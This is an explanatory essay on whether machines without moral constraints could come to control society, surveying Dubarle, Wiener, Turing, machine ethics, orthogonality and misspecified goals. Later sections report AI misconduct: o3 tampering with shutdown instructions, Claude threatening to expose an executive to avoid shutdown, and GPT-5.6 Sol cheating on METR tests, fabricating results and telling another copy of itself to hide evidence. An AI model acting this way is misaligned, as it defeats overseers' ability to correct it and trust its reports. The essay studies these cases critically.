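# Whether machines with no moral constraints could come to decide who runs society

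## What the question asks

People have asked whether machines could govern them for about as long as electronic computers have existed. On 28 December 1948, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published an early version of the worry under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine), by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, theologian and logician. Today the question concerns artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human thought. AI follows what its makers and users specify, whether or not it has anything like a conscience. Such systems might gain control over human affairs, or give that control to whoever commands them.

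Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the article, Triclot (2010) counts the review among the first reactions to the book in the general press and notes that almost no computers worthy of the name were running at the time. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a polemic by a French collective that opposes the whole development, reprints the article in full.

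Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information, for instance on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out how the situation would most probably develop. He then imagined an apparatus of state that covered every political decision, in one country or for the whole planet. He had two existing or nearly existing devices in mind. Anti-aircraft predictors, which aimed guns where a pilot would most likely be, showed that a machine could deal in probabilities, and chess machines showed that one could pick the best move, within limits. He thought government resembled a game as defined by John von Neumann, the mathematician who had worked out a theory of players with conflicting aims. A State with the machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game. It could make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and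 cooperation with the plan, without needing violence from outside the game.

Dubarle did not expect a governing machine soon. He argued that human affairs are games whose rules change during play, because the players react to each result, and the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He thought predictions could hold steady only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or were willing to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. Both conditions are about people, so even in the article that named the governing machine, someone controls it. By September 1950 Dubarle was less enthusiastic about the idea. Triclot quotes him as saying in the review *Esprit* that the means for a scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

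Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length and argued that the danger was that governing machines, "helpless by themselves", would help "a human being or a block of human beings" gain more control over everyone else. He did not fear that the machine "may achieve autonomous control over humanity", because he thought it was far too crude for that. He added that political leaders could manage a population without any machine, using techniques as narrow and indifferent as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought a governing machine of this sort was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, as a game-theoretic technique used by a machine-like group of policy-makers.

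These words come from the revised edition of 1954, but Wiener seems to have held the view earlier. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, calls the first edition the more political of the two and quotes its promise to protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". He also quotes a passage of *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, in which Wiener expressed "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power.

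Wiener's reassurance about machines ruling by themselves is weaker than it looks, though, because it rests on the engineering of his day. The machine could not yet take in the vast range of probability in human life, and this weakness "saves us so far". A few pages later, he warned that a machine which learns is in no way obliged to make decisions that people would have made, or would accept. He developed the point in a 1960 paper, which drew a reply from the computer scientist Arthur Samuel.

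The British mathematician Turing (1951) went much further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another BBC talk that year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He considered the danger remote, and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. People disagree about how much of this he meant as satire, but he had been making much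 the same argument since 1947.

Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a fictional author warns that machines having little consciousness now does not guarantee that they won't develop more later. Turing took from the book the idea of machines in control. Wiener took the idea that machines, which cannot act themselves, conquer mankind by using men as their organs, and he read this as a figure of speech for what people do with machines.

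The two views can both be true. Wiener's requires only a machine that works and a person who wants to use it, so he had little left to prove. Turing's also requires that machines that think better than people would come to control them. His talk doesn't show why they would, and greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, since many clever people have none.

### Three meanings of deciding who runs society

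Turing expected machines to rule. A system rules if a government lets it set the taxes, move the money and direct the police, and eventually no minister, judge or engineer can overrule it, even if the ministers keep their titles.

Machines could also determine which people rule without ruling anyone themselves, by obeying some people and refusing others. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army's drones to surround the parliament. The president stays in power if the drones obey, and the winner takes office if they don't. Rulers have always depended on the obedience of soldiers and clerks, and they would depend in the same way on machines that took over that work. Some writers therefore now worry about "AI-enabled coups", seizures of power in which AI systems replace the many willing helpers a plotter once needed. Replacing those helpers matters a good deal because people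 can refuse orders. Wiener gives less weight to the difference between people and machine parts when he writes that an organisation which uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is already a machine, and that it matters little that its raw material is flesh and blood.

People could also rule by means of machines, as Wiener feared. A modest example is France in 1980, when Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school of administration, wrote in *Le Monde* that the country had 120,000 automated files on its people and that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. Each file covered only one aspect of a person, but anyone who combined them would have a complete portrait. Kalfon wrote, roughly translated, that governing machines make their holders more effective without making them more thoughtful or wiser. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint his piece beside Dubarle's.

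In practice the cases overlap. A ruler who relies on a machine for every forecast and order may find after some years that he can neither check it nor do without it, and then it is hard to say which of them is in control. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a machine that always obeys its owner will never take power for itself, but a person trying to seize power would want to own one.

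The question also requires distinguishing power, authority and control. Power is the ability to bring things about, authority is the entitlement to decide, and control is the ability to direct, correct or stop something. A constitutional court has the authority to annul a law but very little power to make anyone comply, while a gang that blacks out a city has power without authority. A minister who signs everything a forecasting system recommends keeps his full authority, but he has lost control if he can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Dubarle's State would have gained enormous power from its machine but no new authority to use it. Turing's remark about turning off the electricity concerns control, because he imagined people still being able to switch off machines that already out-thought them.

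Machines would control society only if they could direct it and people could no longer correct or stop them. They would not need a legal right to do so.

### Specifications, language models and agents

A specification is whatever tells a machine what to do, such as a program, a numerical goal, a set of instructions or a document of rules. For the calculators Dubarle described in 1948, it was a program and the wiring that suited the problem, which together determined every step of the work. He noted that a flaw in the program could still make the machine do absurd work until somebody corrected it.

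Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Most of the systems now in question are built around a language model, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers train it on books, websites and computer code. At each point in the text, a procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more likely next time.

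After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it has no particular job, so the developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, which people, other models or automatic tests score. This training adjusts the model's numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Several developers also write a document, called a constitution or a model spec, that states how the system should behave and whom it should obey. They can use it to guide the choice of examples and the scoring. Once in service, the model receives its instructions as plain text, typically a company's standing instructions followed by the user's request.

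So a language model's specification comes in layers, which bind it only loosely. Wiener called a feature of behaviour a "constraint" if the builder fixes it unalterably, and a "preference" if the machine tends towards it but can do otherwise. A chess machine that learns, and that has the rules of chess only as preferences, may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. If the rules are constraints, it can go on learning tactics and will still play chess. Training gives a language model preferences. An instruction never to send money abroad makes a transfer less likely, perhaps far less likely. To make it a constraint, somebody has to build a barrier outside the model, such as a separate payment program that rejects every foreign account, and make sure the model cannot alter that program.

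An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. People usually make one by connecting a language model to other software and running it in a loop. The model reads its goal and chooses an action, such as running a program, searching a file or sending an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing again. The loop ends when the model judges the job finished or someone stops it. Agents matter to the question of who runs society because an agent with access to a government's personnel system can dismiss civil servants itself, while a chatbot can only recommend dismissals for an official to carry out.

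### The argument

The argument that machines with no moral constraints could come to decide who runs society has four premises. Here, a moral constraint is a limit that an agent observes because crossing it would be wrong, even when its goal or orders favour crossing it. A machine can lack such limits without being hostile to anyone.

1. Capable machines can lack moral constraints. A system may plan, persuade and organise very well although there is nothing it would refuse to do on the ground that it is wrong.
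2. Following a specification does not keep such a machine in bounds. The authors may have left out something they took for granted, or the training may have produced preferences that differ from what they wrote.
3. Control over society could pass to such machines, because they take it or because people hand it over piece by piece; or it could pass through them to the few people who command them.
4. No one is reliably placed to prevent this. There is no company, government or international body that people can count on both to notice in time and to be able to act.

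If all four hold, machines without moral constraints could come to decide who runs society, in at least one of the senses above.

The importance of each premise depends on the case. For machines that rule on their own account, the argument requires all of the premises, and the first half of premise 3 is the hardest to establish. Turing left that step out, and Wiener denied it for the machines of his own time. For people who rule by means of machines, premise 2 can be false and the conclusion still holds, since a machine that follows its specification exactly is more useful to a tyrant than one that deviates from it. The case of the president's drones depends mostly on premise 1, on whether anything in the machine would make it refuse an order that a decent officer would refuse. Premise 4 matters in all three cases. It is also the only premise about present institutions rather than machines,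 and legislators could make it false without any advance in computer science.

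## What it means for a machine to have no moral constraints

Suppose a minister orders the electoral office to strike the opposition's supporters off the roll. A knowing wrongdoer obeys because he wants a promotion, though he knows the order is wrong and this troubles him. An amoral official obeys untroubled. He can predict that people will call the deletions wrong, but he cares about that only because they might punish him. A rule-keeper refuses because the manual requires a signed form for each deletion, and he will start deleting when the forms arrive. A moral agent refuses because the voters would lose their say in who governs them, and she would still refuse if the forms were signed.

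On the day of the order, the knowing wrongdoer acts the same way as the amoral official, and the rule-keeper acts the same way as the moral agent. Their differences show only when the circumstances change. A promise of secrecy would satisfy the amoral official, but the knowing wrongdoer would still have a bad conscience that a colleague could appeal to. If the names turned out to belong to dead people, the moral agent would delete them, while the rule-keeper would keep waiting for his forms.

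Only the moral agent reliably has moral constraints in the sense that the first premise requires. The knowing wrongdoer has a moral reason, but his ambition outweighs it. The rule-keeper stays within limits, but not because he thinks crossing them would be wrong. A machine without moral constraints could therefore behave impeccably for years, as long as its rules happened to cover every situation it faced.

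### The psychopath, the corporation, the clerk and the language model

Psychopaths are the usual human example of an amoral agent. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) writes that some have a higher IQ than most people, and that they can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is right, but feel no remorse and have no moral convictions of their own. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that other explanations fit the same behaviour. Psychopaths might understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them knowing wrongdoers, or they might be bad at governing themselves in general. On any of these readings, a person can be clever without morality holding them back. Psychopaths are unusual, though, so they tell us little about how often this would happen in machines.

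Corporations are harder to classify. A company that keeps polluting because the fines cost less than the filters treats the law as only a set of penalties to weigh, much as the amoral official does. Yet several philosophers count corporations as moral agents. Semler notes that corporations are not themselves conscious but have conscious members, who can object, leak documents or resign. A corporation's moral constraints may therefore come largely from its staff.

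If an institution's moral constraints come from its staff, it could lose them by replacing the staff with machines. Véliz gives the example of American for-profit colleges, which sell expensive and nearly worthless degrees. They use algorithms to find customers in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter with the same task might wonder whether it was right to prey on these people, and could leave for more decent work. An algorithm can't do either, so replacing the recruiter can remove a moral constraint even if nobody at the college decided to remove it.

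The clerk who only follows procedure is a rule-keeper. Semler discusses a similar figure, who gives every moral reason the weight that a rulebook assigns to it but understands none of them. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities to describe what is missing. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. The clerk gets stuck on the last of these. Véliz imagines a programmer who tries to stop an algorithm from making people suffer by telling it never to make them cry. Vaccinating a child then requires an exception, and there will always be another exception that nobody has written yet. Even so, a clerk who insists on forms protects the electoral roll as long as the forms are hard to fake, and his work is easier for others to check than someone's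 judgement.

A language model trained to refuse is the hardest case, because it could resemble any of the four officials. If developers give high scores to refusals of harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse whatever looks like the requests it met in training, as a rule-keeper would. Training may instead make harm count against answers of many kinds, which would be much closer to acting for moral reasons. Or the model may refuse only where refusing has been rewarded, like the amoral official who behaves while someone is watching. If a model correctly explains why a request is wrong and then carries it out, it might be a knowing wrongdoer or might only have learned how people talk about wrongdoing.

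A model's own explanation cannot show whether it refused a request because of the harm or the wording, since developers also give good explanations high scores in training. A more informative test is to reword a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or to keep the alarming words and remove the harm, and see whether the model still refuses. Researchers have begun to run related tests with wrongful orders. Semler accepts that some existing systems use moral concepts accurately, but does not think that merely using the concepts amounts to having them.

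### Obedience is not morality

A perfectly obedient machine follows only one rule, which is to do what it is told. Boland (2025) argues in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* that developers who test their systems for safety still treat obedience as a substitute for ethical conduct. Obedience is easier to measure than ethical conduct, and a company that admitted its system should sometimes disobey would have to say publicly when. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg principles established that an order does not excuse a person who had a moral choice. Boland points out that we don't consider doctors, soldiers or civil servants safe just because they are obedient, and he wants to hold AI agents to the same standard.

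He goes further and reads two tests from 2025 as early signs of ethical reasoning. In one, OpenAI's o3 model was solving arithmetic problems when a warning appeared that the computer would shut down at the next request. In seven of 100 runs, the model tampered with the shutdown instructions. In the other, Anthropic gave its model Claude a fictional company's email account and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to expose him.

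The evidence for Boland's reading is weak. In the reasoning he quotes, Claude objected that accepting the shutdown would fail the core mission, harm American interests and reduce the country's technological competitiveness. These objections all restate the goal the testers had supplied, and an amoral agent with the same goal could have raised them too. But Boland's general point doesn't depend on these tests. A machine may disobey an order because the order is wrong or because it interferes with the machine's goal, and counting acts of disobedience alone won't show which.

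### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could do more than follow rules. In his 2009 magazine article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor sorted machines into four grades. An ethical-impact agent only has effects that matter morally, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can pick out what matters morally in many kinds of situation, weigh conflicting principles and decide what to do. A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about something). Moor's main example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human.

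Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, which would act from ethical principles and not just in accordance with them. He thought machines could do this without consciousness, just as a chess program plays well without it, as long as they got the right information and processed it well. He didn't think they needed free will either, since people may need it to resist temptation, but engineers could build machines without temptations.

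The comparison with chess is convenient because everyone agrees on who has won a game. But people often disagree about ethics, so Moor proposed judging a robot mainly by the justifications it gave for its decisions. That test was sensible for the machines he had in mind, but it is weak for language models because they can write a persuasive justification of almost anything.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the article, also allowed that an explicit ethical agent might only act as if it had general principles, and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. That describes present language models fairly well. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects Moor's grades altogether and argues that his weaker ethical agents are not agents at all.

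*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines good and evil for machines without asking whether they have minds. The definition depends on a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At that level, a system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Morality is a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For example, an observer could describe a benefits system by the number of eligible people it leaves unpaid and set the threshold at zero. The system would then be good as long as it paid everyone who was eligible. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality", and it extends to animals and organisations.

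The account lets anyone measure a machine's morality, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the features and the threshold. A government that looked only at benefit payments would find its system morally good even if it also removed claimants from the electoral roll. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the further question of whether a system that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

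Véliz thinks that this sort of account leaves out what makes an agent moral. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends just as people do, but feel nothing about any of it. Véliz considers algorithms a partial version of such creatures. She argues that a moral agent has to respond to reasons, and that a consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent. Nothing matters to an entity that cannot feel pleasure or pain, and we have no good evidence that algorithms can. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot. They are not a reason for it to help, because it does not know what an ache feels like. If she is right, Moor's explicit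 and full ethical agents are the same thing, because only something with feelings could act from ethics.

Semler agrees that feelings guide most human moral decisions but denies that moral agency requires them. A machine that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. People themselves understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz would answer that those people have at least felt some pain themselves. Semler then asks why a little experience should be enough to understand so many experiences unlike it, and why nothing else could provide that understanding. The question is fair but doesn't show that Véliz is wrong. Semler also admits that the positive case is partly speculative, since nothing that exists today has moral understanding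 without consciousness.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons. This was true of the systems that sorted job applications at the time, but language models often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason in plain words. It is disputed whether they respond to the reason or only to the words, and the answer is no longer obvious from their behavior.

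These accounts disagree on whether morality can bind a machine or whether people can only make it behave. Floridi and Sanders see no difference, because they hold that a machine that stays within the threshold is as moral as a machine can be. Moor and Semler allow that a machine that feels nothing could still observe a limit because crossing it would be wrong. Véliz holds that people can only make today's machines behave, and that the people who design and use them are fully responsible when the machines don't. She worries that anyone who blames the machine will excuse those people.

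The dispute matters less for deciding whether machines could hand a country to a usurper than for deciding whom to punish. If the army's drones refuse to fire on a parliament, they protect it whether or not they understand what a parliament is for. How well they protect it depends on how far their refusal extends to orders that nobody foresaw, and a machine sensitive to what makes an act wrong would handle those orders better than one with a list of forbidden acts. Engineers can investigate how a machine responds to such orders without first finding out whether it has feelings.

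### The orthogonality thesis

Even if machines can have moral constraints, they may not acquire them automatically as they become more intelligent. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of possible goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) explains the name with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent could sit at any point.

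He starts by defining intelligence, roughly, as skill at finding the means to an end. A search for the best plan can serve any end. A planner has to predict what suppliers, customers and governments will do whether its goal is more paperclips or more hospitals, so being good at prediction doesn't make it more likely to have the second goal. Chess computers are a small example, since they differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal.

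Bostrom also argued that the thesis surprises people because the intelligent creatures they know are social animals, which tend to be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that an artificial mind need not care about such things, "not even to the slightest degree". The post accepts this as an argument about what is possible, but objects to writers who then treat hostile AI as likely, because that claim requires evidence about how people build these systems.

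### Whether a highly intelligent machine would become moral

The main objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise what is right and act on it. Müller and Cannon develop a version of this objection against the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI, which would greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a suitable reading, but that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

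Intelligence in the premise about losing control means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, whereas in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach goals that somebody has already set. An agent that surpassed people in virtually every domain would also surpass them in ethical reasoning. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and even someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligent agent could not do the same.

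They also consider using the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises, but they doubt that a machine intelligent only in that sense would be so dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays far better than any human but has no information about anything beyond the board. This part of their case looks weaker now that language models can use tools to act outside games, although it is still unclear how much general understanding a machine would need to escape human control.

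Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could reason about ethics and reconsider its goal. But if it considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would still judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce. Keeping the old goal would normally produce more, so the machine would keep it.

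Häggström describes an exceptional case in which a machine built to make paperclips would change its goal. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip that comes along. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker agrees and rewrites its goal because that is how to get the most paperclips. So it can change its goal after reflection without considering whether paperclips are worth having.

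The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched goals for that reason, its final goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. It applies to agents with a single fixed final goal, and Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. A language model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from many kinds of scoring, may not have one either. Häggström's reply shows that an intelligent agent with a fixed amoral goal would stay amoral, but it doesn't establish how many real machines have such a goal.

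Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, could take the objection further and argue that a superintelligent machine would presumably discover these truths. But the machine would also have to care about them. Häggström considers a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and suggests reading "killing all humans is bad" as the claim that it would break more of the Ten Commandments. The machine could accept this as true and still have no motive to spare anyone, unless it already wanted people to keep the commandments.

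Some philosophers deny that there is such a gap, holding that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat inclined against it. Followers of Kant argue that reason itself leads an agent to adopt the moral law. Followers of Hume, including Véliz, think that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that the motive has to come from feelings. Even if the Humeans are wrong, the inclination may be weak. The knowing wrongdoer in the electoral office had one and still deleted the names. A machine might also learn everything about what people call wrong, and use it to predict what they will do, without making a moral judgement of its own, as psychopaths seem to do on Véliz's description.

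To show that intelligence guarantees morality, one would have to establish that there are moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and be moved by them, and that this motive would override all its others. Philosophers have long disagreed about each of these claims, so it would be reckless to rely on all of them at once.

The first premise of the argument about who runs society requires only that capable machines are not guaranteed to have moral constraints. They will have them only if somebody puts them there and the training works as intended. The premise does not require machines to be incapable of moral constraint, a much stronger claim that would need something like Véliz's argument about feelings. It would still be true if Moor and Semler were both right that a machine might act for moral reasons, and even if developers who write constitutions for their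 models succeeded in producing such a machine, because some other developers will not try very hard. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book extract in the magazine *Nautilus*, expects some developers to build systems for winning wars or maximising profits, with very little attention to ethics.

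## Why following a specification can go wrong

A machine with no moral constraints could still be harmless if people told it to do the right thing and it did exactly that. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought that people would often get the instructions slightly wrong and find out too late. If a machine works much faster than people can understand it, its owners can turn it off at any moment but don't know when they need to, just as a driver with working brakes can still crash if he sees the wall too late.

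Wiener imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This could happen even though the machine isn't particularly fast and the owner could have seen the problem by looking in the warehouse. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a push-button war. It would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. If people can't interrupt a machine in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

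### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, replied in the journal *Science* that September. In the abridged passage on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, a machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote.

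Wiener had already rejected this view in his paper, citing checkers programs as part of his case. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers, often with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Samuel could fairly answer that the programmer had still written the rules for learning. In the programs Wiener described, the programmer also chose which things to consider, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and learning only changed how much each of them counted.

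Samuel was right that a machine doesn't need a will of its own, and machine learning hasn't changed this. Everything a language model does comes from the text, scores, instructions and tools that people gave it, so people remain responsible for it. But nobody instructs a language model how to proceed, in Samuel's sense. Its developers choose a training procedure and a way of scoring answers, and training determines what the model considers and does. If the scoring rewards copying the answer from a hidden file, the developers have unknowingly trained the model to cheat. Knowing that a model's behavior comes from what people put into it is therefore much less reassuring when they don't know what that includes.

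Samuel also concedes a good deal in his remark about subsidiary intentions. A program that maximises bottle production will derive the subsidiary aim of buying more glass, whether or not its owner can pay for it. The program can therefore bankrupt its owner by pursuing the goal he specified.

Looking back on the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done far more good than harm by then. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had expected machines to bring only the dangers of people's own stupidity in material form, which is close to Samuel's view. But Samuel thought Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because Wiener underestimated what computers would be able to do. Anyone reassured by the computers of 1981 could have been underestimating later ones in the same way.

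*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from a premise similar to Samuel's, that an AI agent has only the objectives people program into it, unlike human employees, who have interests of their own. It concludes, as Wiener did, that the agent's objectives can still conflict with people's. This can happen because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

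### What an incomplete goal leaves out

Lawyers and economists have long known this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both involve turning what someone wants into terms that will guide another party's behaviour. Contracts leave things out because drafting is expensive, people make mistakes, and some terms would be impossible to enforce. People usually manage despite the gaps. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's roses normally won't park a digger on them, because he knows how people behave and doesn't want a quarrel. A machine that pursues only its written goal has no such reason to avoid the roses.

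Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out mathematically when such gaps are harmful. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always benefits from more of any of them, but resources are limited. She gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of these features. The machine then changes the world until it has satisfied this goal as fully as the resources allow. In the basic version, she can't change the goal or stop the machine.

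"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every feature that the machine's goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the goal does mention, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled. The machine reduces the omitted features only because they use resources that could raise its score.

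Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome isn't necessarily bad for the person, since she may not care much about what she lost. They need two more assumptions to show that serious harm is guaranteed. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse for her, which tends to be true when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. The other is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do real damage. Under these assumptions, the machine will eventually push her welfare below any given level, provided an omitted feature has enough room to fall. This is true regardless of which features she left out or how the machine searches for improvements.

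A hypothetical office has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and accuracy, *a*. The true value of its work is √*s* + √*a*, so each extra unit of accuracy adds less value than the last. The office starts with 2 units of speed and 8 of accuracy, and the manager tells a machine to maximise speed.

| Speed | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
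| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine improves the office at first, because the office was too slow. If the manager ended a trial at (5, 5), she would rightly call it a success. Past that point, each further unit of speed makes the office worse, but the speed figures keep improving. At (8, 2) the office is back to its original value, and the last unit of speed alone lowers that value by 0.84.

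The loss stops at 3.16 because accuracy can't fall below zero in this example. An office that started at (0, 10), with no speed and perfect accuracy, would have ended with the same value it started with. If mistakes could also lead to wrongful evictions and lawsuits, the value could keep falling, and the result about unlimited harm would apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its operators care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal includes only the first two. The total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and this happens whichever two features they choose.

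The result depends on the machine pursuing a fixed goal as far as it can, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing either condition can prevent the harm. If the machine can't change any feature the goal omits, each gain in the stated goal is a real gain. But somebody then has to protect a long list of features that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can check the results at regular intervals and revise the goal. If the machine might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, no option has a better worst case than switching it off immediately. If it at least wastes nothing, she can guarantee an improvement by always setting its goal to the features that currently matter most to her. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't interfere with her changes to its goal.

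In the office example, a manager who checks after every unit can stop the machine at (5, 5). If the machine shifts eight units before her first check, the office is already at (10, 0). Wiener had also worried that machines could act faster than people could check them, but he did not prove a theorem about it.

The result applies more directly to the training of language models than to their work, because training keeps pushing up a score. If that score measures whether the work passed and ignores how the model did it, training rewards the model for abandoning honest methods whenever that helps the work pass. The models themselves don't push a single number to its limit in everything they do, so the result doesn't predict that they will ruin every office they work in.

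### Machines that game their tests

Specification gaming means following the literal wording of a specification in a way its writers did not want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a famous example from about ten years ago, in which a program in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers often call this "reward hacking". The o3 model that tampered with its shutdown instructions may have been doing something similar, since a shutdown would have left its arithmetic problems unsolved.

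By 2026 the gaming was serious enough to make measurements unreliable. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

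METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (plausible range 5 to 40) when it counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) when it left those attempts out. It didn't consider any of these figures robust. It also warned that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR writes that it changed no conclusions at their request.

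The cheating also happened outside METR's tests. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

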